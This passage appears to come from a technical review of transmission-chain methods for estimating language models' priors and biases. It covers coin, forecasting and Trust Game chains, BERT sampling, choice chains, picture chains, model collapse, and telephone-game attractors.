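| GPT-4o mini | All heads or all tails, in proportion to the starting share |
| GPT-4o | Almost always all heads |
| Gemma 2 2B | Mostly away from all heads |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Around an even split |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Around an even split |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly few heads |

Only GPT-4o mini followed the prediction for pure repetition. GPT-4o avoided predicting 0 heads, even after ten tails. Because of this one quirk, chains could leave all tails but not all heads, so nearly all of them ended at all heads. Cui and Yu note that this outcome comes from the repeated prompting and does not mean that GPT-4o believes coins always land heads.

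The six models did not include the version of GPT-4 used in the original study, so nobody has shown that its U shape came from repetition. The original chains allow a partial check because they started from 30, 50 and 70 per cent heads. If GPT-4 repeated what it saw, the average final answers for the three starting values should still be about 30, 50 and 70 per cent.

Varying the seed is a limited test. A chain that still depends on its seed has not settled, but this does not prove that the learner merely repeats what it is shown, because the seed's influence also fades very slowly when the learner has a real prior close to the extremes. With the α that Reali and Griffiths estimated for word choice, about 94 per cent of the seed's influence on the average would remain after twelve rounds. If the seed's influence does fade quickly, this does not prove that the learner draws from the posterior,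 as Cui and Yu tend to assume. It will also fade quickly for a learner with an α of 10 who always gives the average of its posterior. That learner's predicted shares will settle with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, compared with 15 for the prior. The two Claude models, whose answers clustered around an even split, could also be giving posterior averages.

Repetition cannot explain the lifespan chains. The observed age is most probable if the man dies at that age, so a model that only maximized fit to the data would always repeat that age as its prediction. None of the six models did this, and each model's lifespan chains from different seeds ended in similar distributions.

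### Three forecasts

The forecasting chains concern three events whose dates nobody can know. Each prompt supposes that a stage that should come before the event is reached by a given year, then asks when the event might happen. The prompts ask when AI might surpass human capabilities in all areas if it reaches human-level intelligence, when carbon emissions might reach zero if all energy is renewable, and when people might colonise Mars if they have colonised the Moon. After each answer, the program draws a new year for the earlier stage uniformly at random from 2024 to the predicted year.

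The median final answers were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony. Zhu and Griffiths call these priors plausible, and note that experts surveyed in 2023 gave a 50 per cent chance of superhuman AI by 2047. In the previous year's survey the date was 2060, so a median close to the 2023 estimate is weak evidence that the chain measured GPT-4's expectations.

The way the program draws the earlier year is harder to defend here than for lifespans. It is reasonable to assume that you are equally likely to meet a man at any age he reaches, but there is no similar reason to think that human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in any year before superhuman AI. Someone who expects superhuman AI in 2060 may well expect human-level AI in the 2050s and consider 2025 very unlikely. If GPT-4's estimates are based on the two stages coming close together, the program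 draws years from a different distribution than the one implicit in those estimates, and the chain no longer converges to the prior.

Suppose a model has no prior over the dates themselves and always predicts the second stage ten years after the first. If its last prediction was *x* years after 2024, the program draws a year that is on average *x*/2 years after 2024, and the model adds ten. The average therefore stays the same when *x* = *x*/2 + 10, which gives 20 years, or 2044. The final answers are skewed, with a median of about 2043. Within a few rounds the seed stops affecting the answers and the chain settles on a smooth distribution of years, but this distribution reflects only the ten-year gap and the experimenter's choice of 2024 as the earliest date.

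Constant gaps of about 9.5, 11 and 14 years would reproduce the three medians that Zhu and Griffiths report. GPT-4 may not have used constant gaps, but the medians alone are not enough to rule this out. One test would be to ask GPT-4 for predictions given first stages in 2025, 2035, 2050 and 2100, without running a chain. If GPT-4 answers as the method assumes, its predictions should hardly change between the early years, just as the best guess of a man's lifespan is about 75 whether he is 18 or 51. If the predictions rise by a year for every year that the first stage moves, the chain has measured the gap. A second test would be to have the program draw the first stage from only the last ten years before the predicted date. A large change in the medians would show that they depend on the experimenter's assumption.

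### Models from 2025 and 2026

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repetition of the original causal, coin, everyday or forecasting chains on models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest extension is *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, in which Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) ran a new numerical chain through 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2.

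Yan and colleagues' chain uses the Trust Game, in which player A sends some of $10 to player B, the experimenter triples that amount, and B decides how much to return. The prompt shows what five earlier players B received and returned, and the model predicts what share a new player B will return. The program then generates five new returns from the predicted share. Yan and colleagues started chains from nine different shares, ran 30 chains from each, and continued for 30 rounds. They checked convergence by comparing the variation between chains with the variation within them, a better check than a single comparison of averages. The chains converged by this measure for all the models, in most cases within 20 rounds.

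People return 37 per cent on average. GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast expected lower returns. The final answers of Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B had two peaks. Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 play as B itself and used three priors to predict what it would return. The prior from the chain had an error of 0.119, compared with 0.127 for the human distribution and 0.161 for a uniform prior. The chain's prior did only slightly better than the human distribution, as one would expect, because GPT-4.1's prior was the closest to that distribution. A limitation of the test is that the chain measures what the model expects another player to do, while the test measures what the model itself does.

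In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues varied the description of player A. GPT-4.1's expected return was 18 per cent for someone neither warm nor competent, 20 per cent for someone only competent, 35 per cent for someone only warm and 45 per cent for someone both. The chain can show how a description changes an expectation. Comparing descriptions also depends less on the exact spread of the answers than comparing the model with people does.

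That spread is doubtful here because the proof requires the model to answer with a random draw from its posterior, while Yan and colleagues describe the answer as the posterior's average. Human returns have a standard deviation of 0.114. A model that expected the same distribution but always answered with the average would produce a chain with a standard deviation of only about 0.08, so it would appear to differ from people even though it shared their expectations.

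Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) extended the idea from single numbers to colour words in *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias*, which studied Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3. A later version, *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, describes chains that started with random systems of made-up colour words. The models reorganised these into more efficient systems, as people do, but only Gemini 2.0 produced the full range seen in humans. The others ended with very simple systems.

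In *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) had Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 redraw connected facts, such as a cat's breed, age and coat, one at a time given all the others. In one test, they asked Llama 3.1 8B for random whole numbers from 0 to 99. The base model's answers were very unevenly distributed when it gave one number at a time, but much closer to even when it repeatedly redrew each of 16 numbers given the other 15. Redrawing left some of the unevenness in the post-trained model's answers.

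Choi and colleagues also explain why a chain can settle without measuring a prior. If the model gives every possible answer at least some probability, the chain has exactly one stationary distribution, even when the model's answers to different prompts fit no single set of beliefs. The distribution is then a compromise between those answers, and no convergence test can detect this. Griffiths has since worked without the assumption that the model reasons by Bayes' rule. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) estimate a prior without a chain and treat it as a summary of the model's preferences.

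## Chains built from missing words, choices, pictures and retraining

In the numerical chains, the model estimated a quantity and a program generated the next data. Researchers have also built chains in which a model fills in a missing word, chooses between two options, copies or describes a picture, or learns from text that an earlier model wrote. Depending on the task, a chain may sample sentences, examples of a category, or the joint result of a model and a training procedure.

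### Refilling a hidden word

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. It gives probabilities for single words but not directly for whole sentences. In *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) used a chain to find out which sentences are likely under BERT when it is given no text. At each step, they hid one random token (a word or part of a word) and drew a replacement according to BERT's probabilities. For example, "food was running short, and winters were colder" could become "time was running out, and winters were colder" in two steps.

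The procedure resembles the one in the proof. The complete sentence is the hypothesis, the sentence with a gap is the data, and the random choice of the gap determines the likelihood, which the experimenter knows exactly. If all of BERT's replacements followed from one prior over sentences, the chain would converge to that prior.

BERT's training does not guarantee this, because it learns to fill each gap separately. Suppose a model knows only two-word drinks orders. When the first word is hidden, it gives "hot" a probability of 80 per cent before "tea" and 50 per cent before "coffee". When the second word is hidden, it gives "tea" a probability of 50 per cent after either "hot" or "iced". Its guesses about the first word imply that tea is more likely than coffee to be ordered hot, but its guesses about the second imply that the choice of drink does not depend on the temperature. No single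 set of probabilities for the four orders agrees with both. The table shows how often each order comes up in the long run.

| How the chain redraws the words | Hot tea | Hot coffee | Iced tea | Iced coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In turn, ending with the first word | 40% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| In turn, ending with the second word | 32.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| One word at random each time | 36.25% | 28.75% | 13.75% | 21.25% |

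If a chain redraws the words in a fixed order, the result depends on that order, and there is no reason to prefer one order to another. Choosing each position at random produces a single stationary distribution. Yamakoshi and colleagues rely on a theorem by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which shows that this distribution approaches the true distribution of the training text as the model's predictions approach the true ones. If a trained model's predictions still conflict, the distribution is a compromise between them, as in the last row of the table.

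Chains of this kind can get stuck. Once "Papua New Guinea" appears, it rarely changes, because any two of the words make the third almost certain. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) states that Gibbs samplers in general may converge slowly when the variables are strongly correlated. Some of BERT's chains repeated the same sentence for 5,000 rounds, each with as many redraws as the sentence has tokens. Yamakoshi and colleagues therefore gave each round a 0.1 per cent chance of hiding every word and starting afresh. They also discarded the first 1,000 rounds and kept one sentence from every 500 rounds after that.

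"Probing BERT's Priors with Serial Reproduction Chains" compared 5,000 sentences from BERT's chain, each 11 tokens long, with sentences of the same length from Wikipedia and a collection of books, which together made up BERT's training text. The frequency ranks of words in the two sets had a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was only 0.48 for a rival chain that accepted or rejected each replacement according to a score for the whole sentence. BERT's sentences had slightly more nouns, slightly fewer verbs and prepositions, and slightly simpler grammar than the training text.

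Yamakoshi and colleagues also recruited 1,016 English speakers to rate sentences from 0 for "very weird" to 100 for "completely natural". Short sentences from the chain scored about 10 points lower than Wikipedia sentences, 15 points higher than those from the rival chain and 25 points higher than those from an older type of neural network. The chain's longer sentences scored 14 points lower than its short ones, but length made no difference to the ratings of Wikipedia sentences. Some of the low-rated sentences were grammatical but contradicted themselves, such as "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters."

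The chain's sentences can be compared with BERT's training text, an independent check that most chains through language models lack. The close match suggests that the chain samples roughly what BERT learned from that text. The comparison can't show whether the remaining differences come from gaps in BERT's knowledge, conflicts between its predictions, or the sampling. The chain also covers only sentences with a fixed number of tokens.

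Researchers don't need a chain to sample sentences from models that write from left to right, such as GPT-4, because they can just let the base model write. But refilling gaps also works for other material. *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases* (2022) describes a chain in which people saw a grid of 16 coloured tiles with one covered and chose its colour. They were asked to choose a colour that would let "a very simple rule" describe the grid, so the chain sampled grids that people find simple, which may not be the grids they expect to come across.

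### Choosing between two options

Sanborn and Griffiths (2007), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, developed a chain that needs only choices. Markov chain Monte Carlo means drawing samples from a distribution by running a chain, and Gibbs sampling is one form of it. In their version, a person sees an object and a proposed change to it, and chooses the original or the changed version. A program then proposes a change to the chosen object, and the process repeats.

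The chain samples the person's idea of a category *c* if the person accepts a new object *x′* in place of the current object *x* with probability

A(*x′* | *x*) = P(*x′* | *c*) / [P(*x′* | *c*) + P(*x* | *c*)].

This is the Barker acceptance rule, which a physicist published in 1965. Under this rule, someone who considers a certain red three times as probable as a certain pink for a strawberry will choose the red over the pink 75 per cent of the time. If the program proposes both changes equally often, a chain at the pink is three times as likely to move to the red as a chain at the red is to move to the pink. The moves balance once the chain visits the red three times as often as the pink, which matches the person's probabilities. The result is a distribution of colours for strawberries, not a measure of how common strawberries are.

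The rule requires people to choose in proportion to the probabilities. If someone always picked the more probable colour, the chain would move to the best strawberry red it could reach and stay there. In *Gibbs Sampling with People*, Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020) show that the chain can still work if people try to pick the best option but judge it with some random error. The chain then settles on the category's probabilities raised to a power and rescaled, with a higher power when the errors are smaller.

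This makes temperature easier to handle than in iterated learning. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, so a 75 per cent preference becomes 90 per cent and the chain visits the red nine times as often as the pink. An experimenter can recover the original three-to-one ratio by taking square roots at the end. Taking square roots failed in the coffee example because the program still generated the data from the original likelihood.

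Harrison and colleagues also replaced the choices with a slider. They described each colour by its hue, saturation and lightness, and participants adjusted one of these at a time to match a word such as "lavender" or "chocolate". This is Gibbs sampling, provided that people's settings are samples from their probability distribution for that dimension given the other two. Each slider setting gives more information than a choice between two options. Other participants rated the resulting colours, and the slider chains reached higher ratings sooner than the choice chains. Averaging ten people's settings before each new step raised the ratings further.

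High ratings show that a chain finds good examples of a category, but not that the examples are as varied as they should be. Averaging is designed to move the chain towards the best examples, so it is a poor choice for measuring how much variety people expect.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, applied both methods to GPT-4, with colours given as three numbers. They compared four ways of finding the colours GPT-4 associates with chocolate, lemons, strawberries, grass, eggshells and lavender. In direct prompting, they asked GPT-4 to name a colour for the object. In direct sampling, they asked it whether a randomly chosen colour matched the object. In the choice chain, GPT-4 picked the better match of two colours, and in the Gibbs chain, it filled in one missing number of a colour code. They set the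 temperature to 1 and ran each method for 500 steps, repeating all but direct prompting four times.

Zhu and colleagues concluded that the two chains were more efficient than the other methods. They based this on how closely the answers resembled those of Harrison and colleagues' participants, and did not report how many prompts the chains saved. The table shows their results averaged over the six objects. Lower figures mean a closer match in both columns, and the distance between distributions runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

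| Method | Distance between the distributions | Distance between the most typical colours |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.96 | 7.2 |
| Direct sampling | 0.96 | 5.0 |
| Choice chain | 0.91 | 4.8 |
| Gibbs chain | 0.95 | 6.6 |

The chains improved only slightly on simpler methods. The choice chain's distributions were the closest to people's on average but still barely overlapped with them, and yes-or-no questions identified the typical colours almost as well. For strawberries, direct prompting gave the closest distribution. The Gibbs chain was more practical than the choice chain because it usually settled within ten steps.

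Part of the distance may come from how the comparison was made. Zhu and colleagues divided the colour space into 1,800 cells and compared each set of 500 samples with the human data, so two sets could differ a good deal by chance. The human colours came from chains that averaged five people's settings at each step, which would make the colours less varied than those from one person's settings. More importantly, GPT-4 may associate different colours with these objects than people do. If so, even a method that recovered its associations perfectly would do poorly on this test. A better check would use the recovered distribution to predict GPT-4's choices between new pairs of colours.

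*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) used a choice chain to measure how strongly Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, favoured different gambles. In each round, the model chose between two gambles, each with its own probabilities of winning $0, $50 and $100. The chosen gamble stayed for the next round, and a program replaced the other with a random one. Across 3,000 choices, the chain visited gambles more often the more the model favoured them. Zhu and colleagues then found a pattern in the model's internal activity that predicted how strongly it favoured each gamble.

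Adding this pattern to the model's activity made it choose the risky option more often in four new decisions, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. This links the chain's result to something that influences the model's other choices. But a pattern based on asking the model directly what sure amount each gamble was worth also shifted its decisions, so the experiment is weaker evidence that a chain was necessary. What a choice chain measures also depends on the question, since the same procedure samples a category when the model chooses the better strawberry red and a preference when it chooses a gamble.

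The newest work, *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026), combines the two methods. A program changes one dimension of a stimulus at a time, and a model that can process images decides whether to accept the change. The model no longer has to express a perceptual judgment as a number, and the chain should still move through a high-dimensional space faster than the original choice chains.

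### Pictures with and without words

Kumar, Marjieh and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction*, returned to Bartlett's method of reproducing pictures, using seven-by-seven grids of red and white tiles. In the picture-only chains, each participant studied a grid for five seconds and then reproduced it from memory. In the chains with language, one participant described a grid in words and the next drew a grid from the description. The researchers ran 100 ten-step chains of each kind with 348 people and another 100 of each kind with GPT-4.

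The comparison relies on an extension of Xu and Griffiths' model in which people infer a pattern, such as "stripes", whether they see a grid or read a description. If people have the same prior over patterns in both cases, and interpret grids and descriptions correctly, adding the language step does not change the grids the chain settles on. A difference between the two kinds of chain would therefore suggest that people expect different patterns when they look than when they read.

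People's chains with language more often produced checkerboards, squares and stripes, while their picture-only chains produced patterns that are harder to put into words. The grids GPT-4 commonly produced were easy to describe in both kinds of chain. Kumar and colleagues measured the grids' complexity by how far a program could compress them, by the balance of red and white, and by the arrangement of neighbouring tiles. Language made the grids simpler on all three measures, more so for people than for GPT-4. The researchers concluded that GPT-4's visual and linguistic representations are more closely connected than people's.

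Differences between the tasks weaken this conclusion. People had to remember the grid, whereas it stayed in GPT-4's input while the model answered. GPT-4 also gave its copy as rows of ones and zeros, so even its picture-only chain passed through text. Language may have changed GPT-4's grids less than people's because it was already part of GPT-4's procedure.

If a copyist made no mistakes, every grid in the chain would match the seed, whatever the copyist expected. GPT-4 evidently made many mistakes, because its grids changed more from step to step than people's did, but mistakes in reading an image don't necessarily reflect expectations about patterns. An experimenter could make the tasks more alike by giving GPT-4 blurred or noisy images, so that it has to guess some tiles, and comparing it with people who copy the same images without memorising them. Longer chains would also help, because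 ten steps may not be enough for the chains to settle.

Other researchers have built chains that alternate between a model that generates images and one that describes them. *Saying the Unsaid* (2025) starts its chains with two concepts on a plain white background and forbids any description of detail or atmosphere, which makes it easier to see what the models add. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) examines pictures of faces. From the second round on, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of successive pictures was generally above 0.75. The paper takes this as rapid convergence and uses only one round in its main experiments. However, successive pictures are also similar in a chain that converges slowly, for instance if each description passes on the person's apparent age and sex. Comparing chains with different seeds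 would be a better test.

### Learning from an earlier model's output

Developers increasingly use text from one model to improve the next. In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) treat this as iterated learning. They assume that each model adopts the most probable hypothesis given its examples, and argue that after enough rounds the chain reaches a peak of the prior. As with the maximising learners in the coffee example, such a chain would not show how strongly a model favours a hypothesis, and with small random samples it might not settle on one.

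Two of Ren and colleagues' three experiments kept the weights fixed and passed examples through prompts. In one, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral-8x7B inferred which of five objects switch on a light and produced examples for the next round. The models became almost certain of a single rule within a few rounds. Copying can have the same effect, as in the coin chains, so this result alone does not show that the models reached a peak of the prior.

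Ren and colleagues also ran a test that gives better evidence, because it changed an expectation in a known direction. They renamed one object "screen" and added a sentence such as "Turn off the screen after the experiment" to the instructions. This wording favoured rules in which the screen did not switch on the light. Those rules became more common over the rounds, and they spread faster when the wording favoured them more strongly.

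In the other experiment with fixed weights, a model invented acronyms from examples. When 4 of the 20 starting examples spelled common words, about 94 per cent of the acronyms did so by the end. When Ren and colleagues passed on only acronyms that did not spell common words, the final share was 25 per cent. Selecting the data between rounds can outweigh the model's tendency.

Their third experiment changed the model's weights. Llama-2-7B wrote several replies to each prompt, another model ranked them by helpfulness, and direct preference optimisation trained Llama to make the best replies more probable and the worst less probable. The retrained model then wrote the next round of replies. The replies grew much longer over the rounds, but more slowly when the judging model was told to prefer concise answers.

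The judge may have favoured length, and the training method may have strengthened a small difference between the replies it compared, so the longer replies don't show that Llama-2-7B's initial prior favoured long replies. When the weights are fixed, a chain's result reflects what the model had already learned, the prompt, and the rules for sampling and selection. Retraining adds the biases of the training procedure, such as which patterns the model learns first and how far the weights move. If each round continues from the previous round's weights, the prior also changes, so the chain has no single prior to measure.

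Training on generated text can also reduce variety without any bias towards particular content. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe model collapse, in which successive models lose rare material and their output becomes less varied. For example, an expression that occurs in one of every 50,000 passages has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a random sample of 50,000 passages. A model that learned only from that sample could never produce the expression again.

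Outside data can stop the drift. Tom's Guide's *AI is destroying itself with 'data cannibalism'* describes a May 2026 study of simple statistical models, in which adding even one real data point always prevented collapse. Real data let the chain recover what it loses by chance, but they also change what the chain measures, as the extra resident's answer did in the coffee example.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses a retraining chain that comes closer to the proof's assumptions. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B each produced 50,000 passages per generation for ten generations. Each generation trained a fresh copy of the original model on the previous generation's passages, so the learners shared a prior and only the text passed from one to the next. An expression missing from one generation's text could also return later, because the original model could still produce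 it.

Rare grammatical constructions lost the most diversity. By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter had kept 32 per cent of their original diversity, compared with 88 per cent for the most common quarter. Use of irregular English verb forms fell by 43 per cent. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived. Word endings also became more regular in German and Turkish.

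Guo and colleagues' main prediction was about how systematically sentence structure follows meaning. Their measure of this rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in Llama-2-7B's text by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping a random 70 per cent of the passages made no real difference. Keeping the 70 per cent that another model scored highest for answering questions, consistency and ease of summary held the measure at 0.48. They interpret this through a theory from language evolution, in which repeated learning makes language simpler and only the need to communicate keeps it expressive. The scoring model stands in for a reader who needs to understand the text.

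The filter shows that selection matters, but the rise and fall is weaker evidence for the theory than Guo and colleagues suggest. A property can rise and then fall in any chain that passes through an intermediate kind of text before reaching its final distribution. Chains seeded with very regular text ended at 0.33, close to the 0.31 of the others, but they may not share a final distribution. Llama-2-7B's measure was still falling between the seventh and tenth generations, so its chains had probably not settled.

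These results also do not separate the models' expectations from the effects of the procedure. Guo and colleagues normally sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and only from the most probable words that together made up 95 per cent of the probability, so each generation left out some rare words before training began. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 moved the peak from the fourth generation to the second. A parallel chain could give the same passages to the original model as examples in a prompt, with the same sampling settings but no retraining. Comparing the two chains, with equally small sets of passages in each, would show how much retraining contributes to the loss of rare forms.

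## Retelling and rewriting chains through language models

When a language model retells a story, the likelihood is unknown, as it is in story chains with people. Researchers therefore measure which details survive, or how long, cheerful or certain the text becomes. The model also receives the same instruction at every step, such as to summarise or rephrase the text. The effects of that instruction build up along the chain and are hard to separate from those of the model's own tendencies, which also build up.

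### Five human studies repeated with ChatGPT

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) repeated five of the human studies with the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT. They used Kashima's story about a couple, Bebbington and colleagues' story of good, bad and ambiguous events, Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar's gossip material, Blaine and Boyer's product descriptions, and Berl and colleagues' two creation stories. They asked ChatGPT to summarise the story, "making sure to make it shorter, if necessary you can omit some information", then gave it each summary with the same prompt. They ran five chains per study, usually for three steps.

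Acerbi and Stubbersfield registered their predictions in advance and recorded which pieces of the original information each summary kept. A third person, who did not know the predictions, checked the coding for four of the five studies. In all five studies, ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of content as people do. The table gives the difference in the share of each kind that the summaries kept.

| Content that ChatGPT favoured | Compared with | Difference in percentage points |
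|---|---|---|
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that contradict them | 5.8 |
| Negative events | Positive events | 11.7 |
| Negative readings of ambiguous events | Other readings | 18.3 |
| Social information | Non-social information | 32.1 |
| Threats | Other statements about a product | 52.3 |
| Negative statements about a product | Neutral statements | 7.0 |
| Impossible, social and negative content in creation stories | Other content | 7.6 |

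The task probably explains part of the very large difference for threats. The text was a consumer report meant to help a friend who wanted to buy the product. One statement warned that the strap of a running shoe could cause sprained ankles, and another that its fabric might smell if not cleaned properly. A good summary for a buyer would keep the warning about sprained ankles and leave out the one about smell, however often the writer thinks either problem occurs.

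The difference for stereotypes is the smallest and comes from a single story. A wife fits the stereotype when she cooks for a dinner party where her husband hopes to win a promotion, but not when she goes out for drinks with friends beforehand. Kashima's story has both central and minor details of each kind, but individual details can still differ in how much the plot depends on them. An experimenter could test whether this explains the difference by swapping the husband's and wife's actions. If ChatGPT favours stereotypes, it should then keep many of the details it dropped before.

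All the differences were statistically significant, but this is little evidence that they would hold for other stories. The five chains in each study started from the same material, and ChatGPT's summaries of a text had varied little in pretests. The statistics therefore show that this version of ChatGPT would treat the same story similarly again.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield also found two differences between ChatGPT and people. Human participants passed on gossip and ordinary social interactions equally well, whereas ChatGPT kept more of the gossip. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that ChatGPT may favour emotional social information, particularly when it is negative, as most of the gossip was. In Kashima's experiment with people, details that contradicted the stereotype sometimes had an advantage early in the chain, while ChatGPT favoured stereotypical details from the first summary onward.

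They attribute the lack of an early advantage to the origin of the bias. In people, attention, memory and the choice of what to tell can each favour different content, but a model's bias, they argue, can come only from its training material. A simpler explanation for this result is that Kashima's participants worked from memory, where a surprising detail can stand out, while ChatGPT had the whole story in its prompt. The training material is also not the only possible source of the bias, since OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further to act as an assistant and the prompt included an instruction to leave things out.

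### Most of the change came in the first summary

ChatGPT made most of its changes in the first step, and the summaries changed little over the next two. Acerbi and Stubbersfield note that most of the change in the human experiments also came in the first step.

This pattern shows that some details were more likely to be kept than others. If every detail had a 30 per cent chance of being kept in each summary, about 30 of 100 details would remain after the first summary, 9 after the second and 3 after the third. If ChatGPT always kept the same 30, those 30 would remain after every summary. The actual summaries were closer to the second case. The first summary had already removed the details ChatGPT tended to drop, and its short length left little else to cut.

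Each teller in a chain of people loses more, so a small difference in survival can grow into a large one. ChatGPT's later summaries lost so little that they added almost nothing, and Acerbi and Stubbersfield acknowledge that a single summary would have been enough to show the biases. The stability of the final version also doesn't show that the chain has reached the model's expectations, because a model that copied every short text word for word would be just as stable.

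Acerbi and Stubbersfield expected that other instructions, such as to elaborate the story or make it funny, might produce more change in later steps. Experiments with less restrictive tasks have since confirmed this.

### Measuring an attractor

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 50-step chains through six post-trained models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Depending on the task, the model had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, write an original text inspired by it, or continue it. The 20 seed texts were scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. They ran five chains per seed for each model and task, at a temperature of 0.8.

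One seed was an angry comment from a Vietnam veteran to someone who had mocked the veteran's war record. After 50 steps of rephrasing, GPT-3.5 had turned it into a calm letter that ends a friendship because the other person won't apologise. After 50 steps of taking inspiration, it was an essay on the value of authentic relationships. After 50 continuations, it was a farewell to a dead friend whose "laughter and light" would always be a beacon of hope.

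Perez and colleagues measured each text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length in characters. Toxicity is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text is rude or disrespectful. Positivity is a score from −1 to 1, based mainly on a list of positive and negative words. Difficulty is an estimate of the years of schooling a reader needs, based on sentence length and the share of long words.

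To locate an attractor, they plotted the final value of a property against its value in the seed for all 100 chains and fitted a straight line:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value.

The slope *s* measures how much of the original differences between texts remains after 50 steps. If the slope is 1, the differences are as large as before, and if it is 0, all chains end at the same average value. Perez and colleagues define the strength of the attractor as 1 − *s*. Its position is the initial value for which the line predicts an equal final value. This is *I* / (1 − *s*), where *I* is the line's intercept.

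Suppose the line for positivity has intercept *I* = 0.3 and slope *s* = 0.4. The attractor then has a strength of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and a position of 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. Positivity moves 60 per cent of the remaining distance to 0.5 every 50 steps, provided each later block of 50 steps works like the first.

| Positivity of the seed | After 50 steps | After 100 steps | After 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
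| −0.8 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

The chains stopped after 50 steps, so the last two columns are extrapolated. They would be wrong if most of the change happened when the model first rewrote a human text, as it did in ChatGPT's summaries. A model that moved a text from −0.8 to −0.02 in one step and then stopped changing it would produce the same line and the same estimated attractor at 0.5, even though the text would never get closer to 0.5.

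Perez and colleagues checked the method by estimating the attractors from the first ten steps and comparing them with the texts after 50 steps. They judged by eye that the texts had moved in the predicted direction. Comparing slopes would be a stricter test. If ten steps give a slope of 0.4 and every ten steps have the same effect, the slope after 50 steps should be 0.4⁵, or about 0.01. A much higher slope would mean that the texts had stopped moving early.

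The estimated position is also unreliable when the attractor is weak. With *I* = 0.03, a slope of 0.95 puts the attractor at 0.6, while a slope of 0.98 puts it at 1.5, which is beyond the top of the positivity scale. A single position can also misrepresent where the texts end up. In the chains through both Llama models, the positivity scores gathered around two values. A straight-line fit still gives only one attractor, which may lie between those values, where there are few texts.

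Perez and colleagues avoid calling an attractor a prior because they do not want to assume that language models have priors in the same sense as people do. The caution is justified, because a model can shorten every text to 400 characters without holding any belief that corresponds to that number.

### Effects of the task, the model and the temperature

Toxicity fell quickly to nearly zero in almost all chains. Positivity changed little when models rephrased texts, but more when they took inspiration from them or continued them. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama model shortened texts on average, while Mixtral and GPT-4o mini lengthened them. In most cases, the texts after many steps differed measurably from those after the first step, especially in the two freer tasks.

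The task clearly affected the strength of attraction. On a scale from 0 to 1, attraction was 0.22 to 0.42 stronger (95 per cent credible interval) when models continued a text than when they rephrased it, and 0.04 to 0.24 stronger when they took inspiration from it. Perez and colleagues also asked Llama 3 8B to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". Larger permitted changes led to stronger attraction, except for length.

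Strong attraction doesn't show that a language model has firm expectations, because in Xu and Griffiths' model a chain also converges faster when each participant gets less information about the original. An instruction that permits radical changes has the same effect. Continuation is the extreme case because the language model passes on only the new text, which removes the seed from the chain after one step.

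The same reasoning may explain the effect of temperature. With Llama 3 8B, higher temperatures strengthened attraction when the model rephrased a text or took inspiration from it, but not when it continued the text. Perez and colleagues suggest that a higher temperature loosens the constraints of a strict task but makes little difference when the task already has few constraints. In Xu and Griffiths' terms, the added randomness works like noise in perception or reproduction.

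Comparisons between properties are less affected by this problem, because the task is the same for all of them. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, exceeding positivity by 0.13 to 0.36 and length by 0.24 to 0.47. But Perez and colleagues chose only five of the 20 seeds for their range of toxicity, so the slopes for toxicity may depend on a few rude comments.

Attraction was weaker in Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o mini than in GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral. The positivity attractor was lower for Llama 3 8B than for most of the other models, and lower for rephrasing than for the two freer tasks. The statistical analysis found no reliable differences between models in the length attractor, but this is not evidence that the attractors are similar. The analysis seems to build in an assumption that such differences would be only a few characters, so it could hardly have detected a difference of several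 hundred.

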